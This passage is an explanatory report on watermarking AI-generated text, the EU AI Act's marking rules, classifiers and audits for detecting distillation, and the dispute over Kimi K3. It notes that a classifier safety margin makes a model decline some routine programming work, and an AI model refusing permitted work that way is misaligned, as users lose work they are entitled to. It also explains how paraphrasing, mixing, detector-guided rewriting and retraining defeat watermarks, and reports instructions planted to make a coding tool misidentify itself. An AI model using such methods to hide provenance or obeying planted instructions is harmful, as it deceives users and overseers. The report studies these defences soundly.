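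Over many sentences, each word is still chosen exactly as often as its probability requires. The choice works like waiting for the first bus from any of three lines, whose buses arrive at random at average rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 an hour. The quantity −ln *R* ÷ *p* behaves like the wait for the next bus on a line, and the word with the largest *R*<sup>1/*p*</sup> has the shortest wait. Together the lines send one bus an hour on average, and the "grey" line sends 0.4 of them, so the next bus is from the "grey" line 40% of the time.

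The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It recalculates *R* for each word in the text and adds up −ln(1 − *R*). In unmarked text, *R* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average score is 1 per word. Marked text scores higher because the model favoured words with a high *R*. Suppose the sentence continued "grey so we stayed home".

| Word | *R* | −ln(1 − *R*) |
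|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| so | 0.95 | 3.00 |
| we | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| stayed | 0.88 | 2.12 |
| home | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Total | | 8.44 |

Five unmarked words would score 5 on average and would reach 8.44 by chance about 8% of the time, so this total is weak evidence that the text is marked. A hundred words with the same average score would total about 169, which unmarked text would reach about once in 250 million tries. Sander and colleagues tested this kind of calculation on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and their detector flagged no more of them than predicted.

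### Why prose is easier to detect than code

After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica". If the model gives it a probability of 99.9%, the watermarking scheme will choose it with almost any *R*, because raising any other word's *R* to the power of 1,000 or more gives a number close to zero. The choice of "Mathematica" therefore doesn't help detect the watermark.

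Sander and colleagues give a lower bound for the average score of marked text, *T* + (π²/6 − 1) × *H*. *T* is the number of tokens, and π²/6 − 1 is about 0.645. *H*, which they call the entropy of the text, is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the chosen tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave each one. *H* is close to zero when nearly all the probability was on a single token at every step, and higher when it was spread over several.

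In the table below, every chosen token in a 400-token text has the same probability, which is unrealistic but makes the sum easy to follow.

| | Free prose | Exact code |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each chosen token | 40% | 99% |
| −*p* ln *p* for each token | 0.366 | 0.00995 |
| *H* for 400 tokens | 147 | 4.0 |
| Score above the chance level of 400 | At least 95 | At least 2.6 |
| Typical random variation in unmarked text | 20 | 20 |

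The mark is clearly detectable in the prose but indistinguishable from chance in the code. By this bound, the code would need to be about 540,000 tokens long for the mark to be as clear as it is in the prose. Real programs are easier to mark than this suggests, because the wording of comments and often the names of variables can vary freely. But the steps that make a program valuable to a foreign recipient have the least room for a mark. Recent reasoning models also tend to concentrate probability on fewer choices for each word than older models do, which should weaken the mark in their prose too.

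The watermark seems to make very little difference to readers. In Meta's test, people compared 6,000 pairs of marked and unmarked answers. They called 79% of the pairs ties and split almost evenly on the rest. Marked answers scored one or two points lower on programming tests, mostly because of small errors such as a missing import statement. However, changing the watermark's key alone could move scores as much.

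### SynthID-Text

With Gumbel-max, the key and the preceding words determine every word the model chooses, so a customer who asks the same question twice gets the same answer, and a repeated phrase can make the model loop. Sander and colleagues designed TextSeal to reduce these problems by switching at random between two keys.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini, chooses each word by a tournament instead. The model draws several candidates at random according to its probabilities, for example "overcast", "grey", "grey" and "windy". The key gives each word a value of 0 or 1 for the first round, and the word with the higher value in each pair advances. The winners get new values for the next round, and the model writes the final winner. Because the draw is still random, the same question can produce different answers. The detector recalculates the values of the words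 in a text and checks whether they are higher than expected by chance.

This mark also depends on how much choice the model had for each word. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* points out that a word with a probability of 94% fills nearly every place in the tournament and wins whatever its values are. In Meta's comparison, TextSeal was easier to detect than SynthID-Text when their answers were equally varied, though Meta was testing its own method against a competitor's.

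### Editing, paraphrase and translation

The detector recalculates each *R* from the preceding tokens, so replacing one token also affects the scores of those that follow. With a window of three tokens, each replacement spoils the score of the new token and the next three. Twenty scattered replacements in a 400-token text would spoil at most 80 scores, leaving at least four-fifths of the evidence intact, but replacing every fourth token could spoil every score. The mark will therefore usually remain detectable after a few phrases are edited, but it may not if every sentence is reworded.

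Paraphrasing, already the easiest way to get text past a filter, also seriously weakens watermarks in every recent test. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) cites results for SynthID-Text from a 2025 comparison by Liang and colleagues. *OpenMarkX* (2025) and *VOW* (2026) each present a new watermark and report that paraphrasing badly weakened it. In VOW's tests, replacing words with synonyms did much less harm.

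| Watermark | Change to the text | Marked texts still detected |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | None | 99.8% |
| SynthID-Text | Moderate paraphrase | 49.8% |
| SynthID-Text | One paraphrase by ChatGPT | Under 30% |
| OpenMarkX | One paraphrase by a small Qwen model | 32% |
| OpenMarkX | Three paraphrases in a row | 17% |
| VOW | One paraphrase by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-5.6 Luna | Under 10% |

The researchers used different texts and detector settings, so the rows cannot be used to rank the three methods. Tamim and Khan also ran a small test with a public version of SynthID-Text. They paraphrased texts in which the detector had found the mark, and it found the mark again in only one of 59 paraphrases. But the detector had missed 24 of 30 marked texts before anyone edited them, so their set-up was probably much weaker than a commercial one. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrases of human-written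 texts.

None of these tests used Claude's own detector. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark and a complete rewrite to remove it. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude generates every word of it. An engineer in Shenzhen who asks Claude for an answer in Chinese will therefore receive marked text, but one who has Kimi K3 translate Claude's English answer may lose the mark, because Kimi then generates the words. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, argues that removing the mark may make the text worse, because someone who does not know which words carry the signal has to change many of them. Worse prose matters to a novelist, but hardly to a reader who only wants to know which line of a program has the flaw.

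Mixing marked text into unmarked text is another way to hide a mark. Meta's researchers put 400 marked tokens into longer unmarked documents. A test of the whole document stopped working when the document reached about 4,000 tokens, but a detector that searched section by section still found the marked passage among 12,000 tokens. That detector failed when the researchers cut the passage into five pieces and scattered them through an 8,000-token document.

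### Article 50 and Claude's watermark

Article 50 of the EU AI Act now requires providers to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The requirement covers text, images, audio and video, and took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The Commission's guidelines, as the law firm William Fry explains, exempt source code and short outputs such as captions, where watermarks work worst.

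The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes how a provider can comply. Most files need both a signed note in the metadata and a watermark in the content. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no watermark. Providers may restrict the text detector to verified experts because text watermarks may be less reliable.

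Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 50 and convince regulators that its own method is adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission's list had grown to 266 by 18 November. The list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. A company that has signed may not yet mark its text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that OpenAI's efforts centred on images and audio.

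Anthropic announced its text watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, on 14 August 2026. Its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists every model from Fable 5.2 back to Opus 3, including the versions available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

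A user in Ohio gets watermarked text because of a European law. Anthropic says it has no durable way to limit the mark by region. Raschka asks why the provider, which adds the mark as the model writes, couldn't add it only for European users. One of his readers replied that the provider cannot know where an answer will end up. Raschka answered that nobody stops a manufacturer from selling a drug in the United States because someone might carry it to Europe, where regulators have not approved it. His objection about who should bear the duty is fair, but the provider still cannot know where its text will go. In June, when Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it had to shut two models down for everyone. Marking everyone's text is a much less disruptive way to deal with the same difficulty.

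The watermark does not identify the user, organisation or conversation. If an investigator finds a marked report in an excluded country, the mark can show that Claude was probably involved, but not which account asked for the report. Researchers have built watermarks that carry a short message, and a provider could use one to record an account number. That would help trace leaks, but it would also let the provider identify a whistleblower from a leaked memo.

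A positive result is also weak evidence of authorship. If a press officer has Claude translate her own statement, the translation will carry the mark even though every idea in it is hers. If Claude only corrects her commas, it may make too few changes for the mark to be detectable. The absence of a mark is even weaker evidence, since the text could come from another company's model, or from Claude before Anthropic added the watermark.

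### Signed credentials on files

When Claude produces an image or another supported file, Anthropic attaches a Content Credential, a note in the file's metadata recording that Claude made or processed the file. The credential follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. Anthropic signs the note with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with free software. No one can forge a valid signature without the key, and altering the note invalidates the signature.

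A signed credential is much stronger evidence than a watermark, because checking a signature does not require guessing from word frequencies. But it is also much easier to remove. A screenshot does not include the credential, and converting or re-saving a file can delete it by accident. The EU code asks signatories to keep any credentials they find in files that customers upload. According to IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, signatories must also forbid users to deliberately strip metadata from AI-generated content. Copying text from a document into a chat still loses the credential, even though the user has not stripped any metadata.

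### Handling marks

Governments and companies restricted the circulation of documents long before language models existed. US agencies mark sensitive but unclassified documents "CUI", for controlled unclassified information, and can add "NOFORN", which means holders may not release them to foreign nationals. Cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, in which "TLP:RED" restricts a warning to the people who received it and "TLP:CLEAR" lets anyone share it.

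Before adding such a mark, an official or contractor has to judge the document's content against a list of controlled categories. The mark usually goes at the top of the page, where colleagues will see it. A company's email software can also search for the mark's words and stop a message addressed to someone outside. The mark needs no secret key and works equally well on code and prose. It is also trivial to remove, for example by copying only the paragraph below it. Removing it does not remove any legal duty, because US export rules apply to controlled technology whether or not it is marked.

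A model's answer usually has no handling mark. A company can partly fix this by giving each answer the strictest mark of any document the model read to produce it. If an engineer uploads a NOFORN manual and asks for a summary, the software marks the summary NOFORN. This rule will sometimes be too strict, such as when she asks only for the manual's publication date. It also does nothing when a customer asks an ordinary question and the model produces something dangerous from its training.

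### Classifiers that flag dangerous answers

In that case, a provider can use a classifier like the ones Anthropic runs on Fable 5. Those classifiers block what they flag, but a provider could instead add a handling mark to a flagged answer or send it to a human reviewer.

The provider must decide how suspicious an answer has to look before the classifier flags it. Suppose the classifier gives each of 100,000 answers a score from 0 to 100, and 100 of the answers are dangerous.

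| The classifier flags answers scoring above | Dangerous answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 100 | 38% |
| 70 | 15 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 catches 25 more dangerous answers and flags 900 more harmless ones, or 36 harmless answers for each dangerous one. Lowering it from 70 to 50 flags 333 more harmless answers for each additional dangerous one. The second step is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous answer does more than 333 times as much harm as flagging a harmless one. That may be true of instructions for a biological weapon, but probably not of a minor software flaw that other tools would find.

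Anthropic deliberately set its hacking classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. The margin on Fable 5 was much larger than on any earlier model. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only the probably harmless requests inside the margin. The drawback is that the model declines some of programmers' routine work, and the classifier Anthropic added in June made this more common.

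A handling mark would be gentler than a block, since a customer whose harmless answer was flagged by mistake could still read it. But if 98% of marked answers were harmless, as in the last row of the table, people would soon stop taking the marks seriously. A mark also does nothing to stop a user the provider wanted to exclude, because that user already has the answer.

### Who has to obey a label

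Origin marks do not restrict where text can go. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that Article 50 requires transparency about AI but does not limit what people may use it for. A European newspaper could find Claude's mark in an article and still publish it worldwide. A provider or government that wanted to stop marked text at a border would need a separate rule and someone able to enforce it.

Such a rule would also require people to be able to detect the mark. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot test a text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic offers its detector only to approved organisations, such as regulators, police forces, news organisations and researchers, and to some companies that must check their own output. An honest company in Brazil that wanted to keep Claude's text out of its training data might have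 no way to do so.

If the detector were public, the people most determined to hide a text's origin could use it to evade detection. *OpenMarkX* tested an attacker who could run the detector privately. The attacker had a model write eight versions of each passage and kept the one with the lowest score. The detector caught only 3% of the selected versions. Letting only experts use the detector makes evasion harder, but it also means that few people can act on the mark.

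Open-weight models are even harder to cover. The software that picks each word normally adds the watermark, and anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can run it with software that doesn't. Researchers have tried training the weights to produce watermarked text, but anyone who has the weights can train them further, which could remove the watermarking. European law may not cover the model's provider either. The law firm Reed Smith explains that unforeseeable or unauthorised use of a system in the EU does not by itself bring a foreign provider under Article 50.

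Handling marks have a similar limit, although anyone can read them. An American contractor who ignores NOFORN can lose her contract or face prosecution, and a security team that ignores TLP:RED will stop receiving warnings. A foreign laboratory that has no such contract and expects no warnings has little to lose. A "not for foreign nationals" mark would even help a laboratory sort through millions of collected answers by showing which ones to read first.

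## Auditing models for restricted training data

If a laboratory ignores a label and trains on the text, its model may contain traces of that text. If an auditor can find the traces and state the chance of error, a provider, court or government can act on evidence rather than suspicion.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose an American company sells a mathematics model that watermarks its answers, and the company suspects that a foreign laboratory has trained a model on them. An audit would go as follows.

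1. The auditor writes down a claim that a test could refute, such as "this model learned from text carrying our key". The null hypothesis is that the model's output has nothing to do with the key. "They stole our technology" is too vague to test.
2. The auditor chooses controls, which are models that did not learn from the marked text. The ideal control has the same starting weights and the same training as the suspect, but with unmarked answers. An outsider can seldom build one, so public models of similar age and ability have to do.
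3. The auditor obtains the suspect's weights or, if they are not available, queries the model.
4. The auditor fixes the questions, the amount of text and the threshold in advance, then tests the suspect and the controls in the same way.
5. If the suspect fails, the auditor looks for innocent explanations. The marked text could have come from web pages, a purchased dataset or another company's student model.
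6. The auditor reports how often controls failed the test and how many suspects the company tested in total.

The more models the company tests, the more false accusations it should expect. Suppose it tests 200 models, 10 of which were trained on the restricted data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best test in *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) detects 86% of the models trained on that data, so the company would make about nine correct accusations and two false ones. At 0.1%, the test detects 79%, and the company would make about eight correct accusations and probably no false ones.

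### How a watermark gets into a student model

Researchers call a watermark radioactive if a model trained on marked text picks up a detectable trace of the mark. In the earlier weather example, the key made the teacher continue "was cold and" with "grey". A Gumbel-max watermark tends to make the same choice after the same words, so a student trained on many copies of the phrase often gives "grey" a slightly higher probability than ordinary English would justify. One such shift proves nothing, but over many thousands of phrases the student's choices move towards the words that the key favours.

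The lean can be very small, so auditing a model takes far more text than checking a single document. In the watermark test described earlier, unmarked text scores an average of 1 per word. Over 2 million words, chance typically moves that average by 0.0007, so an average of 1.01 would be 14 times the usual variation. Over 2,000 words, chance typically moves it by about 0.02, so an average of 1.01 could easily be due to chance.

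Sander and colleagues ran the test under ideal conditions. They showed each student its own training text, one word at a time, and recorded its top prediction for the next word. They scored each combination of context and prediction only once, and ignored repeated contexts within a passage, because a student can copy a word from earlier in the passage even if it has learned nothing about the key.

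Xu and colleagues designed a mark that a student model learns more easily. After every pair of tokens, the key divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the method makes the teacher model more likely to choose green words. The boost is largest for green words to which a stand-in student already assigns high probability, since a real student should learn those most readily.

To audit a model that it can only query, the provider requests the next word after *n* different openings and calculates the share of those words that are green, *g*. A model that was not trained on the restricted data should score about one half. Its chance of scoring *g* or more is at most e<sup>−2*n*(*g* − 0.5)²</sup>. If 52% of the words after 10,000 openings are green, that limit is e<sup>−8</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. With the same share after 1,000 openings, the limit is 45%, so the result is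 not evidence of training on the restricted data.

Chang and colleagues also use only the suspect's answers. They calculate how the weights of a small model of their own would have to change to make those answers more likely, rather than counting words. This gives them a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. They calculate the same kind of direction for text that the teacher wrote under its real key and under 999 decoy keys that it never used for customers. They also remove the part that ordinary mathematics answers have in common.

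They then rank the 1,000 keys by how closely each one's direction matches the suspect's. If the suspect never learned from the real key, that key is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. Preparing the directions takes about 450 hours on one chip. Testing each suspect then takes less than two hours, plus the time to collect about a million tokens of its answers.

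### Marks in scores and in weights

A text watermark cannot reach a student model if the teacher model only grades its work, which is mainly how Zhipu used Claude in one of its campaigns. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) hides a mark in the grades instead. When an answer is good enough, the grader adds 5 points out of 100 for a chosen habit, such as using double quotation marks in code or solving geometry problems with coordinates, and subtracts 5 for the opposite habit. A student trained to get high grades picks up the chosen habits, and the auditor checks whether it shows them more often than 100 reference models do.

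*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a watermark built into the weights of a mixture-of-experts model, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without its watermarking software. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The researchers trained three experts to prefer words from a secret list. To check a text, the owner runs it through its own copy of the model, finds where those experts would have been active, and counts the listed words that follow.

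The thief might then train a student model on the stolen model's text. Even without experts of its own, the student can learn to use the listed words more often in the same contexts. A student trained on answers bought through an API could presumably learn this too, because the owner's copy also produces marked text.

| Study | Teacher and student | Training material | What the auditor had | Marked cases detected | Unmarked cases flagged |
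|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues | 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model; 3-billion Qwen | About 2,000 to 2,400 mathematics solutions | Weights and the training text | All 3 watermarks tried | No rate, as there was one control |
| Xu and colleagues | 7-billion DeepSeek model; 3-billion Llama | Answers to 7,473 school mathematics problems | Queries | 55 of 100 students | 0 of 100 students |
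| Chang and colleagues | 14-billion DeepSeek model; 24 kinds of student, up to 8.2 billion | 1,900 mathematics solutions | Queries | 79% of students with a one-token window, 45% with three | 0.1% by design |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra or a Qwen model as grader; 30-billion Qwen and 8-billion Llama | Grades only | Queries | 8 of 8 students | 0 of 40 other models |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | Two mixture-of-experts models; 8-billion Llama | 40,000 passages | Samples of text | 79% and 81% of texts | 1.4% and 1.3% of texts |

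The last row counts texts of about 300 tokens, while the others count whole models. An auditor who tests 20 texts from a student model would expect to flag about 16 if the model was trained on restricted data, and usually none if it wasn't. A verdict on the model based on all 20 texts could therefore be much more reliable than the 80% detection rate for a single text.

Li and colleagues' test caught all eight student models, but that is a small sample. A test that catches 70% of models trained on restricted data would still catch all eight about 6% of the time. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' test raised no false alarms among 100 controls, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The teacher model also solved fewer problems with their mark (67%) than with a weaker version of it (about 80%).

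A longer window of preceding tokens makes detection harder because each combination appears less often in the student model's training data. With a three-token window, Chang and colleagues' test still detected 78% of student models trained on text marked with SynthID, the method Claude's watermark is based on.

Their false positive rate is correct on average across all keys, but a provider uses only one, and some keys flag clean cases much more often than others. When Chang and colleagues set the rate at 5%, a typical key flagged 4.3% of clean cases, while the worst flagged about a quarter. A provider should test its own key on many clean models before accusing anyone.

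None of the students had more than about 30 billion parameters, and most learned mathematics. It is unclear how well these tests would work on a model the size of Kimi K3.

### Mixing, further training and removal

A laboratory that collects answers from several American companies dilutes each company's mark. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the test did no better than chance when marked solutions made up 10% or less of the training set, but it detected more than 90% of student models when the marked share was 75%. Xu and colleagues also found that their signal weakened as the marked share fell. With images, however, researchers in 2020 could detect training on a set in which only 1% of the images carried a mark.

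The laboratory's later training of the model matters just as much. Chang and colleagues continued to train their marked student models on clean data, then tested them with a three-token window and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Further training | Detected from answers | Detected from weights |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on school mathematics, with rewards | 93% | 100% |
| Imitating clean solutions in several languages | 4% | 100% |
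| Imitating clean solutions on general subjects | 1% | 95% |

Training the model by practice barely affected the mark. Training it to imitate clean text hid the mark from anyone who could only query the model, but the mark remained in the weights. Auditors can therefore apply a much stronger test to a laboratory that publishes its weights than to one that sells only access.

The test on weights requires the text that the student model learned from, and Chang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect an auditor to have that text. A provider may be better placed than they assume, because it has copies of the answers it sent if it has traced the accounts that collected them and kept its records.

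Deliberately removing the mark also works. In Li and colleagues' most advanced setting, the chosen habits were about 15 percentage points more common in the marked student model. Training on examples that balanced the habits cut this to 7.2 points, and rewarding the opposite habits cut it to 1.8. A laboratory can also have another model reword every answer before training. Chang and colleagues found that rewording and imitating clean text can both prevent queries from detecting the mark while leaving it in the weights. The laboratory has to pay for the rewording, but a small model can do it.

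Auditors can also miss a student model by testing it on the wrong subject. Chang and colleagues' student models had all learned from one mathematics collection. At a 1% false positive rate, the test detected 83% of them with questions from that collection, 10% with simpler school mathematics, 4% with programming questions and 1% with ordinary conversation. A model that passes an audit may therefore not have learned from the teacher, or may have learned from it in a subject that nobody tested.

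### Models that call themselves Claude

Without a watermark, people often cite what a model calls itself as evidence of its training data. PC Format's *"Wydestylowali Fable 5". Biały Dom oskarża Chińczyków o kradzież technologii Anthropic* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 had introduced itself as Claude. This is not a confession, because a language model has no memory of who made it and answers "Who are you?" with words that its training made likely.

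Public web pages contain many conversations in which a chatbot gives its name and maker. A laboratory that downloads a large part of the web will collect some of them without querying Claude, much as DeepSeek collected OpenAI's answers.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from Kimi's service to Claude. If a customer asked the service its name during that time and it answered "Claude", the answer might have been true because it came from Claude. An auditor can rule this out by running the downloaded Kimi weights and asking that model the same question.

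A model that gives its own name may still have been trained on another company's answers, since a laboratory can delete every mention of "Claude" from its data. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax planted instructions meant to make Anthropic's programming tool identify as a MiniMax product. Answers collected that way could name MiniMax instead of Claude.

A shared style, such as the same favourite phrases or list layouts, has the same weakness. People post chatbots' answers all over the web, so newer models pick up that style from there. A fair comparison would include several models with training data from the same period, from laboratories that nobody suspects. If those models resemble Claude as much as K3 does, K3's resemblance has no value as evidence.

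Watermarks will have a similar problem. As marked text from Claude spreads over the web, developers will unknowingly train models on some of it, and auditors will need control models that were also trained on some. The dilution results are reassuring, because Chang and colleagues could not detect marked text when it made up a tenth of the training text.

### The accusation against Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched K3, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of taking proprietary American technology. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) describes the charge as large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had developed a special platform for distilling American models, according to *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable*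 (The News International, 2026). PC Format also reports an allegation that Moonshot used servers in Thailand to get around sanctions.

Shen (2026) collects the reactions in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist". Several AI experts called the accusation "political" and "reckless", objecting that the government had not justified it and that nobody owns copyright in a model's output. Others pointed to K3's technical innovations. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days.

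Xian left out Fable 5's first release, from 9 to 12 June. Moonshot could therefore have started collecting answers 36 days before K3's launch, and Fable 5 was online for about 17 of those days.

That is still far too short to build a model like K3 from nothing, so Xian's reply counters the claim that K3 is simply a copy of Fable 5. It does not rule out that K3 was trained partly on Fable 5's answers, because developers usually add distilled answers near the end of training and can collect them quickly, as the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba showed.

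Training on the answers can be quick as well. DeepSeek's collection for R1 contained about 1/3,400 as much text as its base model was trained on. If training such a base model took 90 days, the same chips could train on the whole collection once in about 40 minutes. Several passes, further training and testing would take longer, but they would fit within two weeks.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge, adding that Moonshot had distilled American models to improve its own models at mathematics and software engineering. The agencies list 18 models in their passage on Moonshot but give no number of exchanges, no dates for the Fable 5 collection and no test of K3. They write that Moonshot took "significant" Fable 5 data, which could mean a few thousand very good answers or several million.

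The list mistakenly includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to download and use. It also names one Google model twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and as "Nano Banana". These errors do not make the main charge false, but they suggest that nobody checked the list closely.

### The advisory's dates for DeepSeek

The agencies also write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Most of the 12 American models came out later.

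| Model in the advisory | Public release | Available before the original V3 and R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

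The two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match any OpenAI product name, so they are hard to date.

The agencies may have meant later versions that DeepSeek released under the same names. The company updated R1 in May 2025 and released versions of V3 until December. That would account for Claude 3.7, for example, but not for the agencies' own dates. Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after the middle of 2025, so DeepSeek could not have queried the public versions in the stated period.

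The dates also affect the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the report on the original V3, and at that time GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the only models in the table that DeepSeek could have used. At the prices assumed earlier, buying a collection as large as R1's would have added less than $500,000. The objection is stronger if the "true cost" includes what American companies spent developing the teacher models.

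### Evidence that could settle the K3 dispute

A testable version of the charge is that K3 was trained on answers written by Fable 5. Auditors can access the model because Moonshot has published the weights. The auditor should note which file it tested, because Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, 12 days after the launch, and they could differ slightly from the model that customers first used.

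The radioactivity test is unavailable for K3, though, because K3 went on sale four weeks before Anthropic announced Claude's text watermark on 14 August. Chang and colleagues describe the watermark as applying to models released from that month. Anyone who claims to have found it in K3 would have to explain how it got there, perhaps by disclosing an earlier mark that Anthropic had kept secret.

Anthropic could still run a good test if it has kept the answers it sent to accounts it attributes to Moonshot. Fable 5 could write a second answer to each question, and Anthropic would keep these new answers private. An independent auditor would then compute the probability K3 assigns to each answer. If K3 never learned from the delivered answers, it should assign them the higher probability in about half the pairs.

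With 100,000 pairs, chance typically moves that share by only 0.16 percentage points. If K3 preferred the delivered answer in 51% of the pairs, the odds of chance producing a share that high would be less than one in a billion. The auditor would have to create the second answers with exactly the same model and settings, because even a small change in Fable 5 since June could bias the result.

The test could also miss real distillation. Xu and colleagues note that tests of whether a particular text was in a large model's original training data usually do little better than guessing. Using many pairs helps, and answers added late in training should leave a clearer trace, but rewording the answers before training on them would weaken that trace.

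The best control would be a copy of K3 saved before 9 June, because until then only a small group had access to Fable 5. If that copy preferred the delivered answers just as strongly, the preference would have to come from something other than Fable 5. Only Moonshot could have such a copy. The company could let an auditor examine it and the training records without publishing either.

Anthropic's account records are separate evidence. Unlike a test of K3, they can show that people acting for Moonshot obtained Fable 5's answers. A test of K3 can show that the model was trained on those answers, but they might have come through a reseller's dataset. The strong accusation therefore requires both the account records and a test of K3.

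### Legal consequences of a finding

A contract claim depends least on an audit, because a company that used Claude from Beijing through an account it controlled would have broken Anthropic's regional rule whatever it did with the answers. The audit would help prove that the company also broke the rule against training competing models, and would help estimate the damages. If Moonshot bought the answers from a reseller without agreeing to the terms itself, Anthropic's clearest claim would be against the reseller.

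US trade-secret law covers information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A single answer Claude gives a customer hardly qualifies. Claude's hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate because Anthropic withholds them. Reverse engineering is legitimate under the statute but misrepresentation is improper, so using fraudulent accounts would count heavily against a collector.

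*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) may help providers. In that case, a federal appeals court accepted that using a robot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be trade-secret theft, even though anyone could legally look up a single quote. Anthropic could similarly argue that millions of Claude's answers together reveal something that no single answer does. But Claude's answers, unlike the quotes, are not stored in a database that someone could copy, so a court might not accept the comparison.

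The president can impose sanctions without a court judgment. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, provides for sanctions on foreigners who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. The government decides whether a case qualifies. The act does not apply to distillation if distillation is not trade-secret theft, but the president also has broad emergency powers to impose sanctions.

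The Commerce Department can add a company to its Entity List if officials have specific facts showing that it acts, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy. Those facts could come from account records or intelligence, without testing a model. Suppliers then need a licence to send the company American goods, software or technology. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips legally, but Americans could still download K3. A listing may not prevent distillation either. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Anthropic still attributed a large distillation campaign to it in a September 2026 report.

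Investigators could check the separate allegation about servers in Thailand against shipping and rental records, without examining K3. The November 2026 rule on remote access could cover such rentals, but it took effect four months after K3's launch, so it applies only to rentals that have continued or begun since then.

Two bills are pending in Congress: the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, and the Chip Security Act. Neither would define distillation or make it an offence. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

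## Comparing the partial measures with a national block

The delay from a restriction ends when a substitute becomes available, so the best guide to how long it can last is how far foreign models trail the best closed American ones. The strongest foreign models are mostly Chinese, and nearly all of those are open-weight.

### The length of the gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. Its researchers measure the gap on a given day by counting back to the last day when the leading American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model does now, treating a difference of up to one point as a tie. In mid-December 2025 the best Chinese score was 145.3. The first American model more than a point above that, OpenAI's o3 at 146.8, had come out in April, so the gap was eight months. The longest gap, 14 months, ended in May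 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. It scores models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model has a 50% chance, a model 400 points higher has a 91% chance. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Zhipu released in June 2026, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

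The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models only on hacking. It describes 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself.

| Measured by | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
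| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
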